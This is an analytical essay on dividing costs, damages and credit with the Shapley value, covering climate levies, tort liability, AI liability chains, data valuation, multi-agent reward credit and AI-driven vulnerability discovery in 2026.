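New York's rule needs only one figure for each company, instead of one for every coalition, and officials can calculate most of these from public production records. Companies can still dispute their own or each other's output, but they have less to argue about because the formula doesn't use estimates of the damage hypothetical groups would have caused. The Swedish municipalities chose population shares for similar reasons, although those shares fitted the costs badly. Emissions shares are easier to justify, since they seem to fit heat damage fairly well.

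The main drawback of this simplicity is that small producers pay nothing, even though their combined emissions are large. In the data that Quilcaille and colleagues used, the 14 largest producers account for 30 per cent of all human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, and the other 166 for 27 per cent. Some of those 166 would pass New York's threshold, but many would not. Under the Shapley value, every producer that added to the damage would pay. New York instead collects the full 75 billion dollars from the companies above the threshold, however much others contributed. This may still make sense if billing hundreds of small companies would cost more than it raised.

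The start year is probably the choice most open to dispute. Callahan and Mankin estimate that an emitter with 5 per cent of global emissions caused 4.2 trillion dollars of heat damage if the count starts in 1850. The figure falls to 3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first successful projection of global warming, and to 2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus on climate change.

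New York's total is fixed, so the year from which the law counts emissions affects only how much each company pays, but the effect can be large. The law's sponsor estimated that Saudi Aramco would pay 644 million dollars and ExxonMobil 222 million (Green Energy Times, 2025). These are presumably annual amounts, since the law was meant to raise about 3 billion dollars a year. But Callahan and Mankin, who count emissions from much earlier, attribute almost the same damage to both companies, 2.05 trillion dollars to Saudi Aramco and 1.91 trillion to ExxonMobil. Most of the difference between the two results probably arises because ExxonMobil produced a larger share of its emissions before 2000.

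The sponsor defended the year 2000 partly by arguing that there was no reasonable doubt by then that humans were causing climate change. An argument about fault is odd in a law that applies regardless of fault. The Shapley value wouldn't settle the choice of year either, because someone would still have to decide which emissions to include.

Proportional shares also require a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so it makes sense to add up tonnes from different companies. A regulator could count downloads of AI models almost as easily, but one model might make far more defence spending necessary than another with the same number of downloads.

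## Damage caused jointly by several wrongdoers

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is the American Law Institute's guide to the US law of civil wrongs for judges and lawyers. In one of its examples, Rosaria and Vincenzo are camping separately in a dry forest, and each goes to bed without putting out the campfire. The fires spread, merge and burn down a hunting lodge that either alone would have destroyed. A court has no unit for dividing this loss comparable to the tonnes New York could use to bill oil companies.

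Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose Rosaria and Vincenzo each start a fire, and either fire alone would have burned down the lodge. Neither person caused the loss under the test, because the lodge would have burned down without that person's fire. In cost-sharing terms, each has a leave-one-out cost of zero. Under the Shapley value each pays half, because whoever joins first adds the whole loss and each is equally likely to be first.

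*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses several similar cases, including one in which Able, Baker and Charlie lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain and it rolls over the edge. Any two of them would have been enough, so none of the three is a cause under the but-for test. Nobody could have moved the car alone, so a court can't solve this by asking whose act was sufficient. Whoever joins second adds the whole loss, and each person is second in a third of the possible orders, so each pays a third under the Shapley value.

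Under the Restatement, an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of acts that was enough to do the harm. Able's and Baker's acts were enough together, but Baker's alone was not, so Able's act is a cause. This test determines who is liable but not how much each person owes.

The shares are less obvious when the wrongdoers differ. Suppose three firms pour chemicals into a pond, where more than 75 units will kill the salmon. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. Firm 1 and either other firm together pour in enough to kill the fish, but firms 2 and 3 together do not. In another case, a bridge collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighs 10 units, A has left 6 units on the bridge, and B and C have left 3 each. When the train crosses, A's weight is enough to bring the bridge down, and so are B's and C's combined.

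| Case | But-for test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Pond | Firm 1 owes everything | Firm 1 pays two-thirds, firms 2 and 3 a sixth each |
| Bridge | Nobody owes anything | A pays two-thirds, B and C a sixth each |

The Shapley shares are the same because the two games are duals, like the two versions of the supply-chain example. The but-for test gives opposite answers because it depends only on what happens when one party is absent and all the others are present.

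The Shapley value has a weakness here too. It depends only on which combinations of firms kill the fish, so firm 1 would still pay two-thirds if it had poured in 70 units instead of 50. If the firms paid in proportion to the amount they poured in, the same increase would raise firm 1's share from about 45 to 54 per cent.

Judges have mostly kept the but-for test and treated cases like the campfires as exceptions. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts considers it the right test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. But the exceptions can involve many defendants. Ferey and Dehez quote an example in which 21 companies each expose a worker to 5 units of asbestos, and 100 units cause lung cancer. Each company can say that the other 20 would have been enough to cause the cancer. Under the Shapley value, each company pays a twenty-first of the damages.

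The Shapley value can also give a result that a court would be unlikely to accept. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) describes a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug and a nurse who forgets to give it, which saves the patient's life. The patient still gets worse for lack of treatment. If that is a loss of 20 and death would have been a loss of 100, the doctor adds 100 when joining first and nothing when joining second, and so pays the average, 50. The nurse adds 20 when joining first but prevents a loss of 80 when joining second, and so receives 30. A court would probably want to set a minimum payment of zero, though Lando and Schweizer see it as an advantage that the Shapley value can count harm that a careless act prevented.

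### When each harm depends on the earlier ones

In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) treat the division of damages as a cooperative game, which they call a liability game. For a group S of wrongdoers, c(S) is the damage that would have followed if only the members of S had acted wrongly. This damage is an actual loss when S includes all the wrongdoers and hypothetical otherwise.

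*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) concentrates on wrongs that follow one another. Suppose a careless driver (A) injures a pedestrian, a doctor (B) treats the injury badly, and a clinic (C) botches the operation to correct the doctor's mistake. The driver causes $10,000 of harm, the doctor adds $20,000, and the clinic adds $30,000. Each later harm depends on all the earlier acts, because the pedestrian would not have gone to the doctor or the clinic if the driver had not injured them.

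| Coalition | c(S), thousand dollars |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 60 |

The Shapley value divides each harm equally among everyone whose act it depended on:

| Harm | Amount | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad treatment | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Botched operation | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

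With n wrongdoers, where dᵢ is the harm that the i-th one adds, wrongdoer i pays

dᵢ ÷ i + dᵢ₊₁ ÷ (i + 1) + … + dₙ ÷ n

The driver pays most, although the accident itself did the least harm, and the clinic pays least, because it could have done no harm without the driver and the doctor. In the runway case, the most demanding aircraft pays most, because it needs its long runway whether or not any small aircraft land. If the driver, doctor and clinic were aircraft that needed runways costing 10, 30 and 60, they would pay about 3.3, 13.3 and 43.3.

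The two problems are still closely related. In *Duality and anti-duality for cooperative game theory with economic applications*, Oishi (2015) shows that the Shapley shares in a chain of wrongs equal those for a runway on which the first wrongdoer is the largest aircraft. Here the runway costs would be 60 for the driver, 50 for the doctor and 30 for the clinic, which are their leave-one-out costs.

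One could also charge each party only for the harm it added, so that the driver pays 10, the doctor 20 and the clinic 30. Ferey and Dehez think this may be unfair, because none of the harm would have happened without the driver, but they accept it as a possible judgment. They insist only that every group pay at least the damage it would have caused without the others, and at most the damage that would not have happened without it. In the example, the driver must pay at least 10 and the clinic at most 30.

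Ferey and Dehez call the divisions within these limits the core, but the inequalities are the reverse of those for the Swedish towns. A wrongdoer can't opt out as a town can, and it would be odd if he paid less than the damage he would have done alone just because others acted too. The reversed limits work well for a chain of wrongs, but no division can meet them in the campfire case, because each camper would have to pay for the whole lodge.

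The main argument for choosing the Shapley value within the limits is that a wrongdoer's payment doesn't depend on harm that others did earlier. Ferey and Dehez prove that it is the only rule for these chains that has this property, covers the whole loss, and charges a wrongdoer who adds no immediate harm the same as the next one in the chain. Their version of the nucleolus, which uses the reversed limits, charges the clinic 15. If the doctor had done 10 of harm instead of 20, the clinic would pay about 13.3, even though its own mistake caused just as much harm.

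Additivity is useful in court for the same reason as in a budget. Suppose A and B jointly destroy a fish farm worth 40, and B and C jointly destroy another worth 60. Under the Shapley value, A pays 20, B pays 50 and C pays 30, whether the court hears one case or two.

### Adding degrees of fault

So far the driver pays half of the harm from the bad treatment, however careless the doctor was. The weighted Shapley value changes this by dividing each harm in proportion to fault. Suppose a court puts 10 per cent of the fault on the driver, 30 per cent on the doctor and 60 per cent on the clinic:

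| Harm | Amount | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad treatment | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Botched operation | 30 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 18 | 24 | 18 |

The driver and the doctor split the harm from the bad treatment one to three, the ratio of their weights. The driver still pays for all the harm from the accident itself, since nobody else caused it.

Ferey and Dehez argue that the Restatement tells courts to proceed this way. The first step divides the damages by causation, into parts that different sets of people caused. The judge or jury then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part. A court that skipped the first step and applied the percentages to the whole 60 would charge the clinic 36, more than the 30 it added. For this reason, the Restatement warns against using a single step.

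The match has limited significance because, in a chain of wrongs, a division is within the limits exactly when it is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. Even if a jury chose unrelated percentages for each part of the harm, some set of weights would give the same totals. The theory can therefore show that a judgment respects the limits, but not whether the weights are fair.

An English case from 2001, Webb v Barclays Bank, illustrates the method. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly kept forecourt. Her doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation, for which it held the bank 25 per cent responsible and the trust 75 per cent. The bank therefore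 bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. With equal weights for the amputation, the bank would have borne £109,949.

### Whether courts have used the method

No court appears to have calculated a Shapley value to divide damages. Ferey and Dehez say only that the Shapley value can explain decisions like the one in Webb, and judges can reach such decisions by ordinary legal reasoning.

Some courts do estimate what would have happened if fewer people had acted wrongly. In Dillon, a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy fell from a bridge and grabbed an electric wire that a power company had negligently left exposed. The court reduced what the company owed because the fall would have badly injured or killed him anyway. In 2021, New Jersey's supreme court set out a new procedure for dividing damages between successive wrongdoers. According to Marshall Dennehey's *Supreme Court of New Jersey Provides New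 Method of Apportioning Damages*, the procedure makes it more important for a later wrongdoer to prove how much damage the earlier one caused, which is c(A) in the example above.

Other courts have made the later wrongdoer pay for all the damage it added. In one case, a crew negligently let their ship catch fire at a dock, and the dock's owner sent the ship away before the fire was out. The court made the owner pay for all the extra damage. The Restatement criticises the decision because there would have been no extra damage without the first fire. But both the decision and the even split that the Shapley value would give are within Ferey and Dehez's limits.

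Juries often just name percentages. In a case reported on FindLaw about a broken crane hook, the jury put the loss at 2.1 million dollars. It assigned 32 per cent to one company, 38 per cent to another and 30 per cent jointly to the crane's operator and the suppliers of its slings. Percentages like these are much easier to produce than an estimate for every coalition, but they are hard to check.

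When wrongs form a chain, a court needs only one figure per wrongdoer and can often observe these figures directly. Asbestos cases are harder because removing one company's asbestos doesn't stop later companies from adding to the risk, so a court would need an estimate for each combination of companies. Ferey and Dehez suggest using epidemiological models of how exposure affects the probability of disease.

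### Whether causes come in degrees

Ferey and Dehez describe the Shapley value as a measure of how far each wrongdoer caused the harm. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) deny that one event can be more of a cause of a particular outcome than another. Philosophers have proposed many measures of degrees of causation, such as how necessary an act was or how close it came to being sufficient. These measures give different results, and Baron and colleagues see no good reason to call any one of them the degree of causation.

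They give the example of three bullies. Nobody would have bullied the victim without the ringleader, but another boy did most of the bullying. A Shapley calculation would put the most responsibility on the ringleader, much as it charges the driver more than the clinic. Someone who thinks the boy who did the most bullying deserves the worst punishment wouldn't change their mind because of it.

This objection seems right against the claim that the Shapley value measures causation, but it does little to weaken the case for using the value to share a bill. Baron and colleagues accept that people can reasonably divide responsibility by how much harm each wrongdoer did, how negligent each was, or how necessary each act was. A legislature could likewise adopt the Shapley value because it finds the axioms fair, without believing that it measures anything, but it would have to defend that choice against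 other reasonable ones. In another of their examples, one director loses a company a million dollars through mild carelessness, and another loses it a hundred thousand through gross negligence. Either could reasonably owe more, depending on whether the law puts more weight on harm or on fault.

### Who could have avoided the harm most cheaply

Many economists would start by comparing the costs of different activities instead of asking who caused the harm. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the law should do this. A well-known version of this idea, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, places liability on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. If one company could have prevented an accident for a thousand dollars and the others only for a million, splitting the damages among them may achieve very little.

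A negligence rule already takes these costs into account, which partly answers the objection. Lando and Schweizer define due care as the precautions that minimise the total cost of harm and prevention. A company that could have prevented the harm only at great expense may not be negligent, in which case it owes nothing. The Shapley value divides the damages only among those who fell short of due care.

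Lando and Schweizer also show that the but-for test can give worse incentives than the Shapley value. Suppose two firms can each pollute a river. Either firm's waste alone would kill 70 fish, and both firms' waste together would kill 100. Each fish is worth a dollar, and each firm can avoid polluting for 49 dollars. Both should do so, since they would spend 98 dollars in total to prevent 100 dollars of harm. But if both pollute, the but-for test makes each liable for only the 30 fish that would have survived without its waste. A firm that expects the other to pollute therefore saves money by polluting as well.

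Under the Shapley value, each firm would owe 50 dollars, the average of 70 and 30, so spending the 49 would be cheaper. More generally, if negligent firms together pay for the whole loss and careful firms pay nothing, both firms polluting can't be a stable outcome. Both would prefer to pollute only if neither owed more than 49 dollars, but then they would pay at most 98 of the 100 dollars of damage.

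This is more encouraging than the result for carbon taxes, where equal shares left the food manufacturer with too little reason to cut emissions, because a firm that takes due care under a negligence rule avoids its entire share of the damages, while a firm that cuts its emissions under a carbon tax still pays its share of whatever remains. The negligence result therefore depends on courts setting the standard of care correctly, and it doesn't carry over to a levy that applies regardless of fault.

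It also applies most clearly to firms that act at the same time. Suppose the driver and the doctor have already caused harm, and the clinic could prevent the last 30 of damage by spending 20. Its Shapley share is only 10, so it would rather pay the damages. Ferey and Dehez suggest choosing the weights that give the best incentives within their limits. Here, the clinic would take care if its weight were more than two-thirds. But its weight would then reflect how the court wanted future clinics to behave, which may differ from how much this clinic was at fault.

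### Defendants who cannot pay

Victims care more about being paid than about how fairly the damages are divided. Under joint and several liability, as FindLaw explains, a victim can recover the full damages from any one liable defendant, even if the others are insolvent. Under non-joint liability, each defendant owes only its own share. *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* considers two firms that each owe half of the damages. If one can't pay its full half, the victim bears the shortfall.

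This is a strong objection to replacing joint liability with Shapley shares, but joint liability and Shapley shares can work together. The victim collects from whoever has money, and the defendants then use the shares to divide the cost among themselves. The bank and the hospital trust did this in Mrs Webb's case after she had been paid.

If a defendant is insolvent, someone else has to bear their share. Suppose the driver in the earlier example has no money. Under non-joint liability, the pedestrian would receive only 30 of the 60, from the doctor and the clinic. Under joint liability, the doctor is liable for both later harms and the clinic for the last one, so the pedestrian can recover 50. If the doctor and the clinic split the last harm equally, the doctor pays 35 and the clinic 15. The pedestrian still loses the 10 from the accident, which neither of them caused. Recalculating the game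 without the driver wouldn't help, because the doctor and the clinic would have done no harm without the accident.

For AI, this could shift costs onto the largest companies. If a small open releaser goes bankrupt, a rich host or frontier lab may have to cover its share. That protects victims, but it gives the small company less reason to be careful.

### Liability along the AI value chain

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. National law mostly determines how much the companies then owe one another, so a country could in principle use Shapley shares. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside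 a commercial activity. It also compensates only individuals, so a hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of patching its computers.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it, leaving many questions about fault to the 27 member states. In a 2025 report for Mozilla, the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila proposed that companies along the AI value chain should share liability when a claimant can show fault. Courts would make fault easier to show by shifting the burden of proof or giving claimants better access to evidence. In some cases, companies would be liable even without fault.

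*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the law for suppliers of components and raw materials. It suggests that courts consider each company's expertise, how the AI system was deployed, whether suppliers should have foreseen the use, where safety measures would be most efficient, and how far each company took part in the harmful outcome. The last factor is closest to what the Shapley value measures. Expertise and foreseeability might affect the weights, and the efficiency of safety measures is the cheapest-avoider argument again. A list of factors gives courts useful flexibility, but two judges could apply it to the same case and assign very different shares.

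Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why it is hard to identify a single responsible company. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Deployers adapt the models but often have less technical skill, and users know their own purposes but may not know about the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the user as the main responsible party but share responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

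If a developer, a host and a deployer formed a chain like the driver, the doctor and the clinic, the developer would pay the most under equal weights. Under Reed and colleagues' approach, the deployer could easily pay more than the developer, for example if only the deployer knew that customers were using the model in a hospital.

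## Sharing credit for AI models among data owners, developers and agents

AI researchers calculate Shapley values far more often than courts or water planners do, because they can test what a system does without one of its parts. They usually divide credit instead of cost, so each player wants a larger share, but the formula is the same. The players may be owners of training data, developers of models, or AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). A coalition's worth, v(S), replaces its cost and is usually the performance of what the coalition produces, such as the accuracy of a model trained only on its members' data.

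*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market in which shops sell counts of their visitors to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand. The company might pay 1,000 dollars for each percentage point of accuracy it gains. Suppose three shops have partly overlapping data, so that any one shop's data raises accuracy by 3 points, any two by 5, and all three by 6. A shop adds 3 points if it joins first, 2 if it joins second and 1 if it joins last. Its Shapley value is the average, 2 points, so it receives 2,000 of the 6,000 dollars. Leave-one-out payments would give each shop 1,000 dollars and leave half of the money undistributed.

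The choice of performance measure affects how convincing Shapley's axioms are. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study yes-or-no database queries, where researchers usually give a coalition a worth of 1 if its data yields the answer and 0 if it doesn't. They argue that only two of the four axioms are clearly desirable with this measure.

### Sampling the joining orders

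An exact calculation requires training a separate model for every coalition, which means more than a million models for 20 shops. The number of coalitions is a problem even when the worth of each is quick to calculate. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, timed an example in which the players are possible sites for new facilities. Evaluating every coalition took 0.28 seconds with 10 sites and 559 seconds with 20. A shortcut reduced this to 0.011 seconds, because each customer uses only the best available site, much as a runway built for the most demanding aircraft serves all the others. Training a model on several data sets lacks this simple structure.

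The usual solution is to sample. A computer draws a random joining order, adds the players one at a time and records how much each adds. It repeats this many times and takes the averages. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, show that the number of orders m is large enough if

m ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) × r² ÷ (2 × ε²)

Here r is the difference between the most and the least a player can add, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. If a player can add anything from 0 to 1, then 18,445 orders are enough to estimate its share within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If the player's data can also make the model worse, so that the player adds anything from −1 to 1, the number rises to 73,778.

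The number of players doesn't appear in the formula, which makes sampling attractive for large games. But finding what one player adds in one order takes two training runs, so 18,445 orders take 36,890 runs. With 15 or fewer players, an exact calculation takes fewer runs.

The formula also covers only one share. Estimating all 100 data owners' shares to within 0.01 at the same time takes about 41,500 orders and more than 4 million training runs, based on the kind of argument used in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019). Even this might not be precise enough, because if 100 owners divide an accuracy of 0.9, the average share is 0.009, less than the permitted error. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders.

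These numbers are for the worst case. If someone knows that the amounts a player adds have a standard deviation of at most 0.05, another formula from Maleki and colleagues requires only 500 orders to estimate one share.

Sampling preserves most of Shapley's axioms. The amounts in each sampled order add up to the total, so the averages do too, and a player who adds nothing always gets nothing. Only equal treatment can fail, because one of two identical players may get slightly more by chance.

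Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to training data in 2019 and called the method Data Shapley. The method was practical for small models that researchers could retrain thousands of times.

### Methods that avoid retraining

Retraining a large language model thousands of times to work out how much to pay each data supplier is too expensive. A survey, *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), divides current methods into efficient approximations and substitutes that need no training.

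In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict the Shapley values. Once trained, it estimates them in a single pass, without retraining the original model. The method works only for supervised tasks, in which every example has a correct answer. For generative models, the researchers note that retraining takes a lot of computation and that a coalition's worth is hard to define.

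*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) puts a training record into a language model's prompt and measures how the model's predictions change. The change roughly corresponds to what the record adds if it joins first, so the shares need not add up to the total. Two identical records would both get full credit. That matters less for finding bad records, which is the paper's purpose. Repairing or removing them and then retraining improved accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent overall.

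Other researchers test fewer coalitions instead. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the combined share of a large group of data points. The number of coalitions tested grows roughly in proportion to the number of data points. Estimating each point's share separately and adding the results would make it grow with the square of that number. Each test still requires training a model.

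Lee and colleagues also point out that the Shapley value gives a lot of weight to small coalitions, although a language model trained on a handful of documents produces nothing worth measuring. Faster computers wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers therefore set a minimum coalition size, reasoning that a model with too little data performs about as well as one trained on noise.

Errors in methods that avoid retraining are harder to judge than sampling errors. Taking more samples reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a prediction model that is systematically wrong, and checking that model properly requires the retraining it was meant to avoid. These methods may be acceptable for cleaning data, but they are a weak basis for a payment that somebody will dispute.

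A high Shapley value for a piece of data also doesn't mean a buyer should choose it. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that another selection method does substantially better than picking the examples with the highest values. One likely reason is that the top examples can resemble one another, so a buyer who has some of them gains little from the rest.

### Dividing the revenue from a generated image

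Most of these methods assume that all players contribute the same kind of thing. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, propose a framework for dividing the revenue from an AI-generated image among people who supplied training images, a base model, the work of tuning and combining models, or the prompt. It has three layers:

- The attribution layer calculates each contributor's share of the credit.
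- The mapping layer uses licences recorded on a blockchain to work out who holds the rights to each contribution and what they are owed.
- The execution layer makes the payments automatically and audits a random sample of the work done by the companies that supply the computing.

To compare such different contributions, the framework generates images using only what a coalition supplied and uses CLIP to measure how closely they resemble the finished image. CLIP is a model that turns similar images into similar lists of numbers. If nobody in the coalition supplied a base model, the framework uses a standard one called Stable Diffusion 1.5.

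The framework calculates Shapley values separately for each stage of production. A stage usually has no more than 10 participants, and therefore at most 1,023 coalitions. A formula then reduces the credit for earlier stages, by about 10 per cent for a stage one step from the finished image and 20 per cent for a stage three steps away. Finally, the framework rescales the shares to add up to one.

CLIP scores even unrelated images as somewhat similar, so a contributor who added nothing useful can still receive credit, mainly from joining small coalitions. AME therefore penalises contributors whose stand-alone worth is below 0.5 by counting whatever they add to a coalition of up to two members at only 1/101 of its normal value.

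Shi and colleagues tested this on an image for which someone had combined three models, although the style of one of them, claymation, was almost absent from the result. They asked 100 volunteers to judge the contributions:

| Contributor | Shapley value | AME | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| Claymation model | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Base model | 0.234 | 0.251 | 0.270 |
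| Work of combining them | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.620 |

AME comes very close to the volunteers' figures, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used human judgments to choose the penalty's settings. On another image, AME was closer to the volunteers' figures than an equal split was in four of the five stages, and further from them in the other.

A more basic problem is that the penalty, which is meant for free riders, also applies to essential contributors that have no worth alone. Under the framework's definitions, for example, a base model has no worth in the training stage without data or somebody's work.

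AME is not additive, because both the 0.5 threshold and the rescaling can make the shares for two combined problems differ from the sum of the separate shares. It also does not treat contributors at different stages equally, since two people who add the same worth get different credit if one of them worked further from the finished image. A contributor who adds nothing to any coalition still gets nothing, and the rescaling ensures that the framework distributes all the credit.

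### Crediting agents that work together

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training teams of AI agents. A planner agent splits a question into subtasks, and worker agents carry them out using tools such as web search. Each agent's reward depends on whether the team's answer was right, how much the agent contributed, and whether its tool calls worked.

SHARP describes the contribution part as an approximation of the Shapley value, but for a worker it is simply a leave-one-out difference:

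credit = score with every agent − score without this worker

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To find the score without a worker, SHARP masks that worker's part of the record and keeps everything else. A team with five workers needs five such reruns, while a full Shapley calculation for the workers would need about 30.

Under this method, the shares need not add up to the total. If two workers find the same crucial fact, each gets zero, like the two campers under the but-for test. If three workers each find a different fact and the answer requires all of them, each gets 1, so the credits add up to 3 for an answer worth 1.

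The other axioms still hold among the workers, but not for the planner. SHARP sets the planner's credit to a multiple of the workers' average positive credit, without testing what happens when the planner is removed. A planner that only passed the question on to a capable worker would therefore be rewarded even though it added nothing.

These defects are serious in a rule for dividing money but less serious in a training method, where the credits don't have to add up to a fixed total. Caro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about supply chains, where firms make the best effort only if the emissions allocated to them add up to more than the actual total.

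SHARP seems to help. It averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best rival. On one of them, a test of multi-step questions, the score was 47.00 without individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both.

After training, about 13 per cent of the calls to workers had a positive credit and about 4 per cent had a negative one. The paper suggests that many of the remaining 83 per cent may be redundant. Some probably were, but a leave-one-out difference is also zero when two workers do the same useful work, so the figure doesn't show that the team could have skipped all of those calls.

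*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the full Shapley value for agents. The method would replay the record up to the missing agent's first turn and then let the remaining agents write new messages. This is more realistic than SHARP's method because the others can react to the absence, but it takes many more reruns, and the paper reports no experiments. Under the Shapley value, two agents who do the same work split the credit for it, contrary to the paper's claim that an agent gains almost nothing by duplicating another's work. That claim would be true of a leave-one-out rule.

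### What happens when an owner copies its data

Anyone can copy data at almost no cost, and dividing revenue by Shapley value can make copying profitable. If two sellers offer identical data, each gets half of the revenue. Agarwal and colleagues show that if one of them enters the same data again under another name, that seller gets two-thirds and the other gets a third, although the buyer's model is no better.

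Only the first copy to join a coalition adds anything. With more copies, one of them is likely to join earlier, when overlapping data is still worth more. Han and colleagues prove that, when data overlaps in this way, an owner's total never falls as it adds copies and approaches its stand-alone worth. They also study rules that remove the gain. For one of the three shops in the earlier example, the payments in dollars would be:

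| Rule | Data entered once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2,000 | 2,333 | 2,500 |
| Banzhaf value | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Robust Shapley value | 1,500 | 1,333 | 800 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf value is the average worth a player adds to all coalitions of the other players, with each coalition weighted equally. Han and colleagues' robust Shapley value gives less weight to small coalitions, where a copy is most likely to be the first one present. The last three rules keep equal treatment, additivity and the rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, but the payments they set may not add up to what the buyer pays. An owner could disguise its copies by adding noise, but the researchers show that the owner gains very little if the changes are small.

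Agarwal and colleagues instead reduce each seller's payment according to how similar its data is to everyone else's. In their example with two identical sellers, each gets about 18 per cent of the revenue instead of 50, and if one of them adds a copy of its data, it gets only 9 per cent in total. This makes copying unprofitable, but honest sellers whose data happens to be alike lose most of their income.

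Agarwal and colleagues also prove that if the sellers are anonymous, no rule of this kind can both pay out all the revenue and remove the gain from copying. If three identical data sets are for sale, equal treatment gives each a third of the revenue, so a seller who secretly owns two of them gets two-thirds.

If ownership of the data is known, a market can treat each owner as one player, so owners gain nothing by submitting copies. But they can then gain by dividing their data among several companies, which Lee and colleagues call a shell company attack. Suppose a model is worth 60 with one batch of data, 80 with two and 90 with three. If owner A has one batch and owner B has two, the Shapley value gives A 35 and B 55. If B divides its batches between two companies, all three companies get 30, and B's total rises to 60.

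Lee and colleagues solve this by calculating a Shapley value for each piece of data and adding up the values for each owner. If each batch is a player, B gets 60 whether or not it splits. Charging airlines by the landing has the same advantage. However, valuing each piece separately brings back the problem of copying, since each copy counts as another piece of data. A market therefore needs a way to detect duplicates or find out who is behind each company.

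The effect reverses when contributions are useful only in combination. If two owners' data sets are worthless without each other, each owner gets half, but an owner who enters its data twice gets only a third in total. This would reduce the owner's income when revenue is being shared, but it might help a company that is sharing a bill.

### Reruns and substitutes

Anyone who doubts a figure in one of these systems can check it by retraining the model or replaying the agents. AI defence costs can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe how much hospitals would have spent on software patches if a particular frontier lab had not existed.

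Even when a rerun is possible, someone has to decide what replaces the missing player, and this choice can determine the result. AME replaces a missing base model with Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the original model is only slightly better, its developer gets very little credit, however much work went into it. Yang and colleagues would replace a missing agent with one that does nothing or with an older model, and the two options could give quite different shares.

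For a frontier lab, the substitute would be whatever its competitors would have released if it had never existed. They might have released a similar model a few months later, or moved more slowly without a rival to catch up with. Callahan and Mankin's estimates similarly leave out the oil that other companies would have sold in Chevron's place. Sampling joining orders would reduce the number of hypothetical worlds a regulator had to consider, but the regulator would still have to estimate the defence cost in each one without being able to run the experiment.

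## Who pays for defence against AI-assisted hacking in 2026

Among AI defence costs, the cost of finding and fixing software flaws has the best public records. AI companies have announced what they are giving towards this work, and one of them, Anthropic, publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Far fewer figures are available for the programmers who write the patches and the hospitals that install them.

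### What changed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and shared the model only with selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a computer.

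Experts disagree about how sudden this was. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told the US Congress that it continued a long trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best models would score 87 per cent on a programming test by early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

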